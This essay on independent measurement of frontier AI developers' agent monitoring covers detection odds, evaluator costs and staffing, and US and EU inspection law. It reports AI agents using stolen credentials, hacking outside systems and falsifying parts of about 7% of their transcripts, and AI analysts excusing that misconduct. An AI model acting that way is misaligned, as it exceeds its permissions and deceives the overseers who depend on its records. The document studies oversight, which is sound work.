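If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem exists, and the measurer had a 90% chance of detecting it, a clean report lowers the reader's estimate to 9%. If the chance of detection was only 20%, the estimate falls to 44%. More access tends to raise the chance of detection, but it doesn't guarantee a high one. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had ample access and still missed the corrosion. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen had no access to the company, but they had found a measurement that didn't require any.

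Access and skill also achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Readers can estimate q only if the report describes the access the measurer had. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, the kind of access they had and the broader terms of the work. Apollo Research negotiated a right to make such disclosures for its pilot at OpenAI and calls it "meta-transparency". Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its level of assurance and list what the auditors left out and why, including anything the company refused to show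 them.

For a risk metric, a reader would particularly want to know:

- what the measurer asked for and did not get, how much activity that covers, and what reason the developer gave
- which system the list of agent activity came from, and who extracted it
- whether the tests ran on the monitors in daily use or on a copy, and on what dates
- whether the developer could see the tests in advance
- how much of the material people read themselves, and how much they left to AI

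None of this requires the developer to reveal a secret, so a company that objects to publishing it should have to explain why.

A measurer could also estimate q directly. Before the evaluators begin, someone outside their team could plant 20 faults in the records, such as sessions that no monitor read or flags that nobody reviewed. If the evaluators find 12 of them, q is about 60% for a single fault of that kind. The estimate would probably be too high for real faults, because people can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

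## What outside measurement costs and who can do it

Outside measurement takes evaluators, computing power, a secure place to work and some of the developer's staff time, and it may delay the developer's research. Real figures exist only for evaluators and computing power, so any total is partly guesswork.

### What each part costs

METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. If benefits, recruitment, managers and offices add another 50%, a senior evaluator costs about $750,000 a year, or roughly $3,300 per working day.

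Computing can cost an outside evaluator more than staff. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits on OpenAI's models while investigating the July incident. That is what a customer would have paid, and OpenAI's own cost was presumably lower. The three investigators' time would have cost about $200,000 if they had done nothing else for the four weeks between their first visit and their report. METR also uses a lot of free tokens (the units in which developers charge for their models) for its other evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that refused free tokens to protect its independence would need a much bigger budget.

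Nobody appears to have published the cost of a secure room for AI evaluators, but weak security at an evaluator's own office can also be expensive. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reported that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and used $600,000 worth of credits, and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, and the key only gave access to public models. Losing a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious.

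The developer's engineers, lawyers, managers and security staff also have to set up an assessment and keep it running. Charnock and colleagues give no figure for this work, but they point out that much of it is the same as for bringing on a new employee. They suggest using standard contracts and appointing one person to coordinate. Some of the work may also help large developers meet California's existing requirement to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI.

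There is no published figure for the delay that outside measurement causes either, but Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the July incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An outside team that prevented one such incident might save a developer more time than it took up.

### What nuclear plants and banks pay

US law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. In recent years each operating reactor has paid a flat fee of just over $5 million a year. The agency also bills operators for time spent on their plants, at $318 an hour in 2025. If a plant's two resident inspectors each bill 1,500 hours a year, together they cost the operator about $950,000. Most of what operators pay therefore funds specialists, research, rule-making and headquarters, and AI oversight would need some version of these too.

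The European Central Bank collects around €650 million a year in supervision fees, nearly all of it from the 110 or so largest banks in the euro area. The average is €5 million to €6 million per bank, though bigger and riskier banks pay more. These figures leave out national supervisors, who provide many of the staff and often charge fees of their own.

The NRC's fees go to the Treasury and Congress sets the agency's budget, so an operator cannot punish an inspector by taking its money elsewhere. American banks have had more choice of regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, changed its legal form, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator that got its funding from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A fee on AI developers would protect measurers best if developers couldn't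 choose who received it.

The fee could be flat or rise with a developer's size. Charging by the amount of agent activity would be fairer to smaller companies, but it would give every developer a reason to leave agents off the list an outsider uses to calculate coverage.

### An estimate for five developers

Suppose that five frontier developers each host a resident team. The yearly cost per developer is

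N × (S + D) + C + R

where N is the number of evaluators, S is the full cost of each one, D is the cost of the developer's staff time per evaluator, C is computing and R is the secure room with its equipment. The estimate uses these values:

- N is 8. Six evaluators work on site, like METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, and two work elsewhere and recheck the results.
- S is $750,000, from METR's top advertised salary plus half.
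- D is $250,000, which assumes that every four evaluators take up the time of one developer employee who costs $1 million a year.
- C is $4.8 million, enough to repeat the computing for METR's OpenAI investigation every month at customer prices.
- R is $500,000, which is a guess.

The result is 8 × ($0.75 million + $0.25 million) + $4.8 million + $0.5 million = $13.3 million per developer, or $66.5 million for all five. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

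| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Total for five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators per developer | 8 | 4 to 20 | $46.5 million to $126.5 million |
| Full cost of an evaluator | $750,000 | $400,000 to $1.5 million | $52.5 million to $96.5 million |
| Computing per developer | $4.8 million | $1.6 million to $20.8 million | $50.5 million to $146.5 million |
| Secure room and equipment | $500,000 | $100,000 to $2 million | $64.5 million to $74 million |
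| Evaluators per developer employee | 4 | 8 to 1 | $61.5 million to $96.5 million |
| Delay to development | None | None to one day a year | $66.5 million to $203.5 million |

Delay affects the total cost more than anything else. The last row is calculated as if each developer spends $10 billion a year on research and computing and each day of delay wastes a whole day's spending, about $27 million. The real loss would probably be smaller, since staff can do other work while a training run waits. Even so, a measurement that pauses training could easily cost more than the team that carries it out. Reading last month's logs avoids the cost of delay because training can continue.

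Of the other assumptions, computing matters most, followed by team size. The ranges are also judgements, and a wider salary range could change that order.

Developers could afford outside measurement. The estimated cost of $13.3 million per developer is between two and three times the flat fee for one American reactor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, about six times the estimate for all five developers, although neither company has said how much of it will pay for measurement.

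### Forty evaluators

Eight evaluators at each of five developers would be 40 people, more than METR's entire staff of 35 in August 2026. Barnes told Business Insider that METR would like to be many times larger and can raise the money, but cannot find enough people.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, or about $2 million per employee. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

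Britain's AISI is larger, with a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26 and more than 100 technical staff. It also has to cover other subjects, such as the misuse of AI in biology and hacking, so only some of its staff could work on monitors.

METR's website names eight companies with published frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Its list of updates from March to early November 2026 includes eight assessments of a developer's models, monitoring or risk reports, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Amazon, G42, Microsoft and xAI appear in neither the assessments nor the report.

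Demand for evaluators is likely to grow much faster than this. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. For eight developers, that would mean eight audits and 24 evaluations a year. Leading developers also release important models every few months, so a newer model may already be out by the time an evaluator finishes a report.

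### Why evaluators are hard to find

Testing a frontier AI system takes largely the same skills as building one. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should include every role on the development team, because nobody can audit the work of a role the audit team lacks.

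A team of eight would be far too small by Chiodo's standard, but that standard seems too strict for some risk metrics. A careful data engineer who has never trained a frontier model can compare a list of agent sessions with the monitoring records. Much rarer skills are needed to devise realistic sabotage for measuring the catch rate, or to judge whether training rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning.

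People with those skills can usually earn more at a developer. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* mentions reported pay packages of up to $100 million at Meta, about 200 times METR's top salary, but notes that base salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are far lower. The largest packages go to very few people and usually cover several years. Ordinary developer staff often receive shares as well. A non-profit can't match these, and independence rules forbid evaluators to hold shares in a company they assess. An engineer who leaves a developer to become an evaluator may therefore have to sell or give up their shares, then wait out a cooling-off period before going back.

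Higher salaries at METR would help, but some of the people they attracted would come from other evaluators. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Advocates of outside auditing also warn that training more such people may take longer than many expect.

### Borrowing and sharing people

Secondment is the quickest way to get more experts. A developer could lend an engineer to an evaluator for a year and keep paying their salary. But the engineer would keep shares in one developer while inspecting another, and would return with knowledge of a competitor. It would be safer for seconded staff to build test tools and train evaluators while others take the measurements.

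Shared teams would make better use of the experts who are already independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks some of the skills needed. In the exercise at OpenAI, two people attacked the monitoring system for three weeks. At that pace, a pair could visit five developers in 15 weeks. Three rounds a year would leave only seven weeks for preparation, writing and holidays, so two rounds is more realistic. The pair's labour would cost $1.5 million a year, much less than employing a pair of specialists at every company. However, the pair would know the weaknesses of all five developers' monitors, so their laptops would be an attractive target for thieves.

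Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress who is drafting a bill on independent auditing with Don Beyer, told Irwin that the government would do some of the auditing until enough private auditors exist. The government would have to recruit from the same small pool, usually at lower salaries.

### Large audit firms

Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work at Anthropic. Accenture could add more people than any non-profit. A firm of this size already has vetted staff, secure offices, insurance and lawyers, and it can move people between clients. These advantages help with the routine parts of the job, such as checking coverage every month.

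A large firm has less of an advantage in attacking monitors, because that work depends on a few unusually good people. Large firms also tend to sell other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly wrong. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting to their audit clients. A similar rule in AI might exclude Accenture from measuring Anthropic, because Accenture relies heavily on Anthropic's products.

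If the number of auditors grows quickly, buyers will also need a way to recognise the good ones. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California passed two laws in September, one setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and one creating a registry of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation with several grades and a non-profit body that could withdraw it from bad auditors. Accreditors could test whether applicants find planted faults, and buyers would learn more from the results than from a certificate for attending a course.

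### AI agents as auditors

METR had too few people to read the material from OpenAI. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the roughly 1,300 transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a 90,000-word novel, so reading everything would take 60,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. At $750,000 a year, that would cost $30 million, 75 times the value of the credits METR used. Outsiders who want to examine agent activity on this scale have to use AI for most of it.

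Worryingly, the AI analysts sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating and described those agents' actions too charitably. One analyst did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which meant the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

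Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, semi-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Adding a second AI reviewer may not help. In this case, the second analyst was sympathetic to the agents, like the first, and made the error worse. Both analysts ran on models from the same developer as the agents.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An AI analyst that trusts such a transcript could describe it accurately and still be wrong about what happened.

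People therefore have to check a random sample of the analysts' work. Reading 1% of METR's material would take one person about 600 hours, or nearly five months, and cost about $300,000. Without this check, nobody would know how often the analysts excused misconduct. AI agents are easier to trust with narrower jobs, such as matching session numbers in two sets of records, because a person can quickly check the answer.

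### Whether evaluators have better things to do

Evaluators who spend their time counting monitored sessions at a developer can't spend it inventing better tests or working out how models learn to deceive. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from research and pre-release testing. METR plans to spend its new money on many projects, including risk assessments, incident investigations, and studies of what AI can do autonomously and how much it speeds up its own development. A resident team at every developer would compete with all this work for the same people.

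Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, has a related doubt. He told Krywko that reading random samples of AI interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. If he is right, a large programme of routine sampling could produce precise figures about known kinds of misbehaviour while leaving the best researchers no time to look for unknown ones.

But developers already employ many people who study monitoring and alignment, and those employees cannot supply an independent figure for their own company. When an outside researcher moves from general research to measurement, others continue the general research, while the researcher takes on work that almost nobody else can do. Charnock and colleagues also expect demand for embedded assessments to eventually increase the supply of evaluators.

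Much of the conflict disappears if experts do only the work that needs them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Once an expert has written a repeatable test, a less specialised colleague can rerun it. If three of the eight evaluators at each developer need frontier skills, covering five developers takes 15 such people instead of 40. The other 25 could come from data engineering, statistics and ordinary security testing, where far more people are available.

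Fifteen experts would still equal over 40% of METR's staff. For the next year or two, it probably makes sense to measure coverage at every developer and reserve expert attacks for developers that already monitor most of their agents, since coverage limits how much misbehaviour any monitor can flag.

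## Legal powers to enter, measure and act on the result

Even an evaluator with enough staff and money needs an American developer's permission to work inside the company. The table lists arrangements roughly from weakest to strongest. None lets an outsider arrive unannounced, and a public body does or commissions the measuring only in the last.

| Arrangement | Who may measure | Notice | What they may demand | What follows a bad result |
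|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company engages | The company arranges the work | Whatever the company agrees to show | A report to a board committee |
| California's SB 53 | The company itself | None needed | The state receives confidential summaries | A penalty, but only if the company broke the law |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators that the company engages | The company arranges the work | "Appropriate" access | The company weighs the result in its own decision |
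| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor that the company hires | Yearly, by arrangement | Evidence that the company followed the law | Evidence of a breach, if there was one |
| Massachusetts proposal | An evaluator that the company hires | At least every 120 days, by arrangement | Tests for each type of catastrophic risk | Publication |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | Its own staff or experts it appoints | A written request with a deadline | Documents and access to the model | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fines |

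### Promises and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and have an outside auditor or evaluator also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

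The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company could meet the third requirement either by letting experts attack its monitors for months or by paying a consultant to confirm that the monitors exist. The board committee is probably the most useful part for a risk metric, because it lets an evaluator report a bad result to people who did not produce the original figure.

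The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, carries penalties but does not require measurement by an outside party. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of AI. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents this as a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims.

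Verification is the weak part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's supporters dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). California lawmakers have since returned to the idea with a stronger bill, which would station independent auditors inside the companies, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December.

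SB 53's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. The law does not provide for unannounced visits. Twelve a year would give a 72% chance of catching a monitor that is off one day in ten, but even then, a $1 million penalty would deter only violations that gain the developer less than $720,000. A developer that spends $27 million a day spends that much in about 40 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could hurt a company much more than the fine.

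Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent auditor to check every year that a developer complies with the law. It also requires the developer's published framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Charnock and colleagues quote both provisions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

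### European powers

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most powerful models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

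Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access through an interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider, including for refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

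For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum penalty is €1.5 billion. With a 72% chance of detection, that would deter gains of up to about €1.1 billion, roughly 1,500 times the gains that a single maximum penalty in California would deter.

However, the Commission must send a reasoned request and set a deadline, so it cannot surprise a company as it can in competition cases, where its officials may search offices without warning. Its powers also suit some metrics better than others. The right of access covers the model, which helps with measuring covert misbehaviour in tests, but measuring the missed share requires records of what a company's own agents did. The Commission could request those records as information, but a developer might reply that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, which describes much of the work that internal agents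 do.

The Act's reporting duty has a similar weakness. Providers of the most powerful models must tell the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty's scope is uncertain because it depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 that involved RubyGems, a software distribution service. A monitor's poor catch rate is even less likely to require a report, since the monitor can miss a third of all sabotage for months before any of it causes a serious incident.

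### Compliance with a promise and measurement of a risk

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a compliance review as an independent party's assessment of whether a company follows its own safety framework. A risk measurement does not depend on that framework.

A compliance audit and a measurement of missed misbehaviour can rank developers in opposite orders. Suppose one developer promises to monitor at least half of its agents' activity and monitors 52%, while another promises 99% and reaches 97%. Both have monitors that catch 75% of the misbehaviour in the activity they cover. The first developer passes its compliance audit despite missing 61% of misbehaviour, while the second fails despite missing only 27%. If only compliance has legal consequences, developers have a reason to promise less.

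Compliance audits still have advantages: the auditor has something definite to check, less specialised staff can do much of the work, and a breach has a clear legal meaning, whereas nobody has agreed how high a missed share must be before a company has to act. One way to combine audits with measurement would be to require developers to set a numerical limit for each metric in their frameworks. Auditors would then have to measure the metric before certifying compliance. Somebody other than the developer should approve the limit.

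Massachusetts may become the first state to require both a yearly compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, and separate evaluations of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, regardless of the developer's own guidelines (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). A catastrophe means at least 50 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

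Anthropic supports the proposal, and OpenAI prefers the Illinois model. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like checking a car's brake lights every year, while the Massachusetts evaluations were like taking the engine apart. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. That concern is reasonable for tests before release, but counting last month's monitored sessions would not delay any model.

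One version of the text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, would require the developer to publish a summary of the compliance audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general, who would enforce the law, would at first get only the same redacted copy as the public. The developer would have to keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

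The proposal may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the Senate passed it in July as one section of an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions. Negotiators from both chambers received the bill on 30 July and had not agreed on a common text by 3 December. If both chambers do not pass one by 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

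### Surprise inspections and the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, which limits how an American agency could inspect a developer without warning. In 1975 the owner of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, refused to let a federal workplace-safety inspector in without a warrant. The safety law allowed inspections without one, but the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that this part of the law was unconstitutional.

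The ruling still allows unannounced inspections. An agency can get this kind of warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if it chose the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and a judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm. A lottery is probably as neutral as a criterion can be, so random inspections of AI developers would fit this rule well. But a legislature would first have to give an agency the power to inspect, and none of the American laws described above does so.

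The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law against trade in stolen cars, and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search. For an industry that is already closely regulated, it set three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
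2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Frontier AI could probably meet these conditions under a well-written statute. Its developers themselves warn of catastrophic risks. A company can switch a monitor back on in minutes, so an inspector who has to leave to get a warrant may find nothing wrong by the time they return. If a random draw selects the records an inspector must read, the inspector has almost no discretion.

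It is harder to show that frontier AI is closely regulated in the first place. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, although they need licences and must keep guest registers. It noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. American regulation of frontier AI consists of a few recent state laws, which mostly require companies to publish information, so by that standard frontier AI has a weaker claim to being closely regulated than hotels do.

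The best reply comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a mine. The Court said that a long history of regulation could not be the only test, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could then never be inspected without a warrant. *Patel* also distinguished hotels from the four industries because running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. A defender of surprise inspections of AI developers would rely on both points. They would probably lose today, but would have a much better case if Congress passed detailed safety rules for frontier AI that included inspections.

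Even then, an agency may not need the exception for records. The problem in *Patel* was that hotels had to hand over their registers on the spot, with no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. Allowing time for an objection could let a dishonest company edit its logs. But if the developer has already registered hashes of the logs with independent servers, edits would be detectable, and a few days in court would not harm the measurement. An agency would still need a warrant in hand to check, unannounced, whether anybody responds to an alarm at three in the morning.

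### Consent and licences

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and those who act for it, so it does not restrict private evaluators whom a developer invites in. METR, for example, works at Anthropic with the company's permission. If a law instead forced developers to admit private evaluators without notice, a court could well treat the evaluators as agents of the state and apply the same rules to them. Consent avoids this problem, but the company can usually withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when a measurement is going badly.

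Consent to inspection is more durable when it is a condition of a licence. In *United States v. Biswell*, a 1972 case about a gun dealer, the Court reasoned that someone who accepts a federal licence in a heavily regulated trade knows that inspectors will come. Nuclear plant operators accept resident inspectors on similar terms, and would risk their licences by locking them out. There are limits on the conditions governments can attach to a licence, but access to safety records is closely connected to the purpose of licensing a dangerous activity.

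The United States does not require a licence to train frontier AI models. The nearest substitute might be a contract in which a federal agency buying a company's AI agents requires access to the monitoring records, although the company could avoid that requirement by giving up the contract.

### Amodei's outline and its critics

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would work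 inside developers, as they already do at Anthropic.

The government could also use a defined administrative process to block a release or stop a training run if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. If he is right, the constitutional position would also change, because the government could make access for inspectors a condition of permission to train. Federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could generally impose stricter ones.

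This is much stronger than what Anthropic had been proposing to Congress in private. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented policies the company had advocated since June.

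Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". Here the phrase means that a leading company shapes the rules to suit itself, not that inspectors come to favour the company they inspect. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations of this kind. Rules with high fixed costs do favour large companies. A resident team would cost $13.3 million a year, which is over a quarter of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million and a negligible share for Anthropic.

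A revenue threshold would solve most of that problem. At California's threshold of $500 million, the same team would cost a company at most 2.7% of its revenue. The charge is a stronger objection to the power to stop training, because an agency that relied on the leading companies' expertise might set thresholds that suited them. It is a weak objection to outside measurement of a missed share, which would reveal flaws in Anthropic's monitors as much as in any other company's. Sacks's alternative of letting companies police themselves would also leave the leading companies in charge of the rules.

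Other critics distrust Amodei's role for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good argument for letting a public body choose the evaluator, but a weaker one against the November outline, which gives government more power than any current American law does. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that called for shared limits on AI's abilities but, as Parekh notes, named no government role and no means of enforcement.

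A more technical objection is that the law would depend on measurements nobody knows how to make. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to an earlier federal framework. Loss of control had no agreed method of evaluation, "severe risk" was undefined, and the framework left a government testing centre to develop the methods later with the companies. A law that let an agency stop a training run because of a "severe risk" would invite years of litigation over the phrase. Coverage is much easier to define, so a legislature could require developers to measure and report it now and add the harder metrics as methods improve.

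Congress is not close to passing a law along these lines. A bipartisan bill from June would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In November, members of both parties published an outline of another bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

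### Who has to act on a bad number

Suppose an evaluator measures a missed share of 36% at a company that has published 11.8%. The result matters only if someone who can change the company's practice learns of it and has a reason to act.

**A safety executive** can act fastest. Anthropic took less than a day to fix one problem that METR reported. The executive could connect the forgotten research group to the monitors that afternoon. But the executive may have approved the 11.8%, and may lack the authority to stop work that earns money. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

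The board can overrule management, and the Accord's signatories have promised to give an independent committee this job. Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as recipients. But a board depends on others to tell it whether a problem has been fixed, and an evaluator who is no longer on site may not know.

**A regulator** can compel a company to act if it has the legal power and sees the evidence. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this route for the most serious or unresolved cases, and suggest that the evaluator write a separate, largely unredacted report for the government. They expect developers to resist a clause providing for this while the arrangements are voluntary. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.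 That deadline suits a three-week visit, but a permanent team never completes its assessment, so the 72 hours should start when the evaluators find the problem. Even then, a missed share of 36% might not count as an imminent risk.

Publishing a bad result can embarrass a company and give customers, investors and legislators a reason to pressure it. The Massachusetts proposal attaches no other consequence to a bad risk evaluation. Publication works slowly and is unsuitable for details that an attacker could use before the company fixes the problem.

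The American laws now in force don't require any of these people to act merely because the outside number is worse, though California may impose an indirect duty. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a company's management of it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that had honestly overlooked a research group could probably rely on the exception, but this would be much harder if it kept publishing 11.8% after an evaluator had shown it the missing sessions. So a private measurement could matter legally even before anyone publishes it, as long as the Attorney General eventually learns of it.

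It would be better to settle the response before the measurement. An agreement or statute could give the developer two weeks to correct any figure that falls outside the evaluator's error margin, or to give evidence that the evaluator is wrong. Here the margin runs from 31% to 42%, so the developer's figure of 11.8% would trigger the rule. If the two sides still disagreed, a second measurer would do a back-check. In the meantime the developer would have to base its decisions on the worse figure, because otherwise it would gain by prolonging the dispute. The safety executive would be responsible for the repair, and the board would decide whether unmonitored agents could keep working until the repair was finished.

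The rule could require more inspection rather than a shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly responds to a poor indicator this way, and an AI regulator could do the same until it knows what level of a metric is dangerous. But the regulator should set the steps in advance, so that it cannot delay action the way the NRC did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.
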